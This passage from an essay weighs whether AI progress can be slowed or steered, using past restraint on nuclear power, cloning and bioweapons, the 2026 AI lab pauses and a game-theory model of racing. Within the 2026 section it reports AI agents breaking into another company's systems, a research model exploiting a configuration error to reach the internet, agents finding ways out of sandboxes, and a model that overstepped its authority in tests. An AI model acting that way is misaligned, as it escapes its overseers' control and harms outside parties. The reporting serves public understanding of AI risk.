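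A spurt might also affect only narrow skills, such as writing faster code, and do little for work whose results are hard to check. Cunningham and colleagues allow that a narrow spurt could still spread if it led to a method by which AI learns efficiently while in use. Today's models lack this ability, which makes them very unlike people. In a 2025 survey they cite, experts gave a median chance of 20 per cent that the growth of effective compute would triple in speed by 2029, and superforecasters, who have strong forecasting records, gave 8 per cent. Researchers would need figures that AI companies mostly keep private to improve on these guesses, above all how quickly the companies' algorithms are improving and how much they spend on running AI for their own research.

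## Whether human choices can change the course

How fast AI improves depends partly on whether its developers choose to slow down, as some did in 2026. Such a choice could change whether a technology arrives, when it does, what comes before it, or what form it takes. These effects are easy to confuse because one can lead to another. If a country delays a weapon by ten years and engineers develop a defence in that time, the delay has also changed which comes first, and that may be nearly as good as preventing the weapon.

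### Four technologies that people held back

Katja Grace, co-founder of the research group AI Impacts, thinks people exaggerate how hard it is to hold a technology back. In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), she listed valuable technologies that seemed to be progressing far more slowly than they could because of worries about safety or ethics. Four of them show how much restraint can vary.

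| Technology | Who held back | Cost to them | How long | Substitutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | Italy, Germany and, in part, the United States | Billions of dollars and thousands of lives a year | Decades | Coal and gas, later wind and solar |
| Human cloning | Apparently everyone | Small so far | Since the 1990s | For medicine, stem cells made from adult cells |
| Germline editing (changing genes that children inherit) | Nearly everyone | Unknown, and mostly in the future | Since the 2010s, with one known breach | Screening embryos |
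| Biological weapons | Most countries, though the Soviet Union cheated | Probably small | Since about 1970 | Nuclear and conventional weapons |

Resistance to nuclear power is the best documented. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* dates it to 1964, when a power company gave up its plan for a reactor at Bodega Bay in California. Italians voted against nuclear power in 1987, and Germany decided in 2011 to close its reactors. AI Impacts estimates that such decisions lead to the loss of 1 to 10 billion dollars and 1,000 to 10,000 lives a year.

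AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* explains how restraint on nuclear power reinforced itself. A new technology usually gets cheaper by a constant fraction each time its total output doubles. Nuclear power followed that pattern until about 1970, when regulation and public opposition began to slow construction. With fewer plants to work on, engineers learned less about building them cheaply, and the high costs then discouraged new plants. But this restraint was local, and France built reactors while Italy closed its own.

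Researchers in Scotland announced in 1997 that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, from an adult cell. Companies now clone dogs and horses, but nobody has credibly reported the birth of a cloned person. Human germline editing has happened at least once. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that twin girls had been born from embryos he had edited, and a court sent him to prison. Grace finds it notable that countries have avoided editing people without explicitly agreeing to avoid it, even though editing might make those countries more competitive.

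The history of biological weapons shows that restraint can fail in secret. The United States renounced them in 1969, and most countries joined a treaty against them after 1972. The Soviet Union signed the treaty and then secretly ran an enormous weapons programme for about two decades.

Restraint lasted for decades in most of these cases, but cloning is the only one where it has prevented the technology from arriving at all. More often it changed when the technology arrived or which countries used it.

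### Is restraint limited to things of modest value?

Determinists such as Barnett and colleagues can explain all four cases by arguing that people gave up technologies that had substitutes or would take decades to bring benefits. A country that cloned its best scientists would wait about twenty years for the clones to grow up, and a country with nuclear missiles gains little from anthrax. Grace herself wonders whether biological weapons are useful.

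AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* collects cases in which someone could expect to gain a lot from a technology but gave it up because of harms that would fall on others. One candidate is the human challenge trial, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. Such trials might have made covid vaccines available more than a month sooner, which AI Impacts values at trillions of dollars. Yet nobody ran one until several vaccines had already passed ordinary trials. Ethics boards have good reason to refuse these trials, because they take the blame if one goes wrong and get little credit if one saves lives.

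But the trillions would have gone to the whole world, and it isn't clear that any vaccine company would have earned much more by finishing earlier. AI Impacts calls this the biggest reason to doubt that its cases show strong resistance to temptation. The determinist could still be right about technologies that quickly reward whoever builds them. AI seems to be one of those, so these cases are only weak evidence that people could give it up.

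Even with nuclear weapons, which Barnett and colleagues consider the proper test, the record is mixed. Nine countries have them, though many more could have built them, and the world's stockpile has fallen from about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s to roughly 12,000. Nobody prevented the weapon from arriving, but treaties and alliances limited how far it spread. (For countries such as Japan and Germany, an ally's nuclear protection was a substitute of sorts.)

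Grace also argues that economic forces are weaker than people assume. American regulators barred human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the disease killed about 500,000 people a year. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939. She suspects that people who worry about AI treat any economic pressure as irresistible and any temporary delay as worthless.

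Her other reply is that a machine likely to destroy its owner has no value to the owner, so no one has an economic incentive to build it. People could coordinate on avoiding it without a treaty, much as they coordinate on not eating sand. This works only if the builders believe in the danger. A company that sees a 2 per cent chance of disaster and an enormous reward for success may well go ahead.

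### Choosing what comes first

Drago doesn't expect anyone to abandon advanced AI. He thinks people can choose which kinds to develop first, an approach called differential technological development. In "Technocalvinism" he gives the example of renewable energy, which governments subsidised for decades while it was too expensive to compete. (He puts it at close to half of electricity production, though the worldwide share was nearer a third when he wrote in 2025.)

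This can work because a technology can get cheaper as its output grows, though nuclear power did not. Suppose a new energy source costs five times as much as coal and gets 20 per cent cheaper each time its total output doubles. It matches coal after about seven doublings, when total output has grown about 150-fold. Few people would buy it before then without a subsidy, but it needs no subsidy after that. A temporary choice to subsidise it can therefore have a permanent effect by deliberately using the lock-in that Arthur described.

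Drago wants the same for AI that helps people do their jobs rather than replacing them. He thinks people should act now, because workers can pay for such tools only while they still have wages. He also thinks the choice lies with relatively few people, since talented AI researchers are so scarce that Meta reportedly offered one more than a billion dollars.

Barnett and colleagues could accept the renewables example, since solar panels and coal do the same job. Drago's harder problem is that AI tools for workers and AI replacements for them use the same underlying models. Solar panels can get cheaper without making coal cheaper, but a model that becomes a better assistant also becomes a better substitute for the person it assists. Subsidies would have to go to things that improve only the model's use as an assistant, such as ways for people to check its work.

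Steering AI development would be easier if Kulveit is right that humanity is getting better at coordinating. He sees a race between people who build technology for coordination and people who build machines that make human labour worthless. There is some precedent for successful coordination. In 1987 governments agreed to phase out the gases that were destroying the ozone layer, and every member of the United Nations eventually joined. But this was an easy case because industry had substitutes for those gases.

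### The slowdowns of 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Under the new policy, it would pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors.

OpenAI paused that summer, after its agents had broken into another company's systems. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported on 18 August that the company had halted training of its most advanced models and moved resources to safety. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, compared the mood to a yellow flag in motor racing, when drivers slow down and may not overtake, except that no formal agreement bound the AI companies. OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it restarted its largest planned training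 run on 28 August. GPT-6 Astra began reaching customers six days later.

In September, OpenAI again suspended training of its most capable models after a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The company sent teams of agents to look for ways out of its research environments, and they found several. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that training resumed on 1 October, after the company fixed the flaws. OpenAI now trains these models without internet access, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents*.

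OpenAI also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authority in tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). By late November it had released a later model, Astra 6.2, as Mowshowitz notes in *AI #196*.

Meanwhile Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for the whole industry to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that safety work could no longer keep up with AI's abilities. He hoped to gain "an extra year or two" (quoted in The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*). He wanted independent evaluators working permanently inside each company, common limits among companies in democratic countries, and then an understanding with other governments, including China's. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to admit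 evaluators too, and Elon Musk said that Amodei was right (Financial Express, *‘We must slow the pace’*).

The US government did not join in. President Trump said the country would not slow AI development, the Associated Press reported in *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution* (2026). His administration signed a voluntary accord with six technology companies and set up a channel with China for reporting AI incidents, but neither limits how fast anyone may develop AI.

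After Anthropic gave METR access to internal data and staff, METR found in November that the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a post in which Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He added that the company had redacted a lot of the report, partly to keep rivals from learning how to speed up.

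On 30 November Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had also delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said the company wanted to better protect the model's weights from theft and improve the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it does what its developers intend. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic won't use it to make later models more capable.

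### Delay without a change of destination

A six-week delay is small compared with the speed of AI progress. The leading score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has been rising by 14 points a year, so six weeks amounts to about 1.6 points, less than the uncertainty in many models' scores. OpenAI's 11 days amount to less than half a point. If Anthropic really works twice as fast as before, it would still make 92 weeks of progress at the old speed in a year that included a complete six-week stop. The actual stop was only partial, since smaller-scale research continued.

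A short delay matters more in a close race. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. By pausing, Anthropic therefore risked a real part of its position, more than a simple story about competition would predict.

Sceptics doubt even that. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or can check the new one, and that the company kept releasing products throughout. It had also told investors about a delay of more than a month before its shares began trading. Even so, according to the blog, some of the schedule probably did change, because a false statement to investors carries legal risk.

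Most of these pauses also don't meet AI Impacts' definition of a resisted temptation, because the companies had self-interested reasons to pause. Stolen weights would hurt Anthropic, and agents that break into other companies' computers expose OpenAI to lawsuits. Pausing to fix such problems isn't giving up on the technology, just as an airline that grounds its planes to fix a fault isn't giving up on flying. Anthropic's wish for better alignment fits the definition more closely, since badly aligned AI could harm many people with no connection to the company.

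None of the companies has ruled out a kind of AI that it could build. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then get there first. Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman came closer. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that they suggested limits on how much smarter than people AI may become. But the limits would be flexible, so they too would only control when smarter AI arrives, unless someone decides to keep them fixed.

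A delay could still affect the outcome if it changed the order of events. Suppose that dangerous abilities are 24 months away and reliable safeguards are 36 months away. A six-week delay would leave the safeguards more than ten months late. A one-year delay would close the gap if safety work continued at full speed. Making safety work 50 per cent faster would also close it without any delay, because 36 months of work would then take 24. Anthropic's staffing changes may matter more than the six-week delay. The company has moved dozens of engineers from improving its models' abilities to safety and security, and more than 100 other employees are following.

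The length of the gap is unknown. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) argues that making the risk very small would take many years. American companies' lead over China's is much shorter than that, so Lifland thinks a slowdown in one country isn't enough. He would pause AI research as soon as possible to show China that the United States was serious, try hard to negotiate, and resume slowly if the talks failed. Amodei and Lifland both believe that people can change the course, but they disagree about how long it would take.

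### Beliefs that help to make themselves true

People's beliefs about inevitability can affect whether they manage to slow down. Suppose two laboratories must each decide whether to pause without knowing what the other will do, and each values the possible outcomes as follows.

| | The other pauses | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| This laboratory pauses | 4 | 0 |
| This laboratory races | 3 | 2 |

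Both laboratories would most like a joint pause, but pausing alone is the worst outcome for either. If a laboratory thinks the other will pause with probability p, pausing has an expected value of 4p and racing has an expected value of 3p + 2(1 − p), so pausing is better only if p is more than two-thirds. Two laboratories that are each 70 per cent confident that the other will pause will therefore both pause, while two otherwise identical laboratories that are 60 per cent confident will both race. In each pair, both laboratories will then find that their trust or distrust was justified.

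Someone who persuades both laboratories that the race is inevitable can therefore help to cause it. The effect is stronger with more laboratories. If there are six, and a pause achieves nothing unless all of them join, each has to be about 92 per cent sure that any given one of the others will join to be about 66 per cent sure that all five will (0.92⁵ ≈ 0.66). Evaluators inside the laboratories could help even if they never stopped a training run, because each laboratory would have better grounds for trusting the others.

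Drago suspects that Mechanize calls full automation inevitable to recruit people who might otherwise refuse to work on it. Waging Nonviolence (2026), a publication for activists, similarly calls talk of inevitability an industry strategy to make people complacent. They may be right about the motive, but a self-serving claim can still be true. Drago also runs an AI company, which would benefit if recruits believed him instead.

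Believing too much in free choice causes the opposite mistake. Suppose that racing while the other laboratory pauses is worth 5 instead of 3, because the winner takes the whole market. Racing is then better whatever the other laboratory does, so pausing isn't worthwhile even for a laboratory that is sure its rival will pause. Appeals to responsibility won't stop laboratories from racing for long, but a penalty can. If a laboratory is fined 3 points for racing, then racing is worth 2 against a rival that pauses and −1 against one that races, so both laboratories do better by pausing.

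Under competitive pressure, Anthropic abandoned its pledge to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards. Amodei also admits that leading the field to set a good example speeds everyone up. He now wants Congress to make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next one. A law would also spare rivals from having to agree privately to slow down, which may break competition law.

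Nobody knows which of these situations the companies are in, and it may depend on how much their leaders fear the technology. A leader who thinks winning the race would be a disaster has the preferences shown in the table, but one who thinks it would only be risky may prefer to win.

### What would separate the views

Amodei has said that Anthropic will delay pretraining beyond January if its security still isn't good enough. If the company delays after a rival has clearly overtaken it, and accepts the loss, competition is weaker than determinists think. If it starts on time, that will show very little, because determinists and their opponents both expect short delays.

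A legal waiting period would be a better test. Determinists should expect the leading work to move abroad, or Congress to repeal the law once American companies fall behind. If the law lasted for years and other countries copied it, Kulveit's hope would look more reasonable. He should also expect each serious incident to produce a faster and more binding response than the one before. Four months after the July 2026 break-in, the response in the United States was still mostly voluntary.

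Choices might also affect what AI is like without affecting when it arrives. If people breed AI as they breed dogs, companies with different standards should produce systems that behave differently even when their abilities are equal. If Hendrycks is right about selection, those differences should shrink as competition gets fiercer. Contingency theorists should expect a subsidy for a neglected method to achieve much more now than in ten years.

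A determinist would find it hardest to explain why nobody built a kind of AI for a decade if several rivals knew how to build it, it had no substitute, and it would pay for itself within a year. AI that designs its successors without human involvement could become such a case, but only once it was clearly feasible. Until then, nobody could tell whether companies were holding back or were unable to build it.
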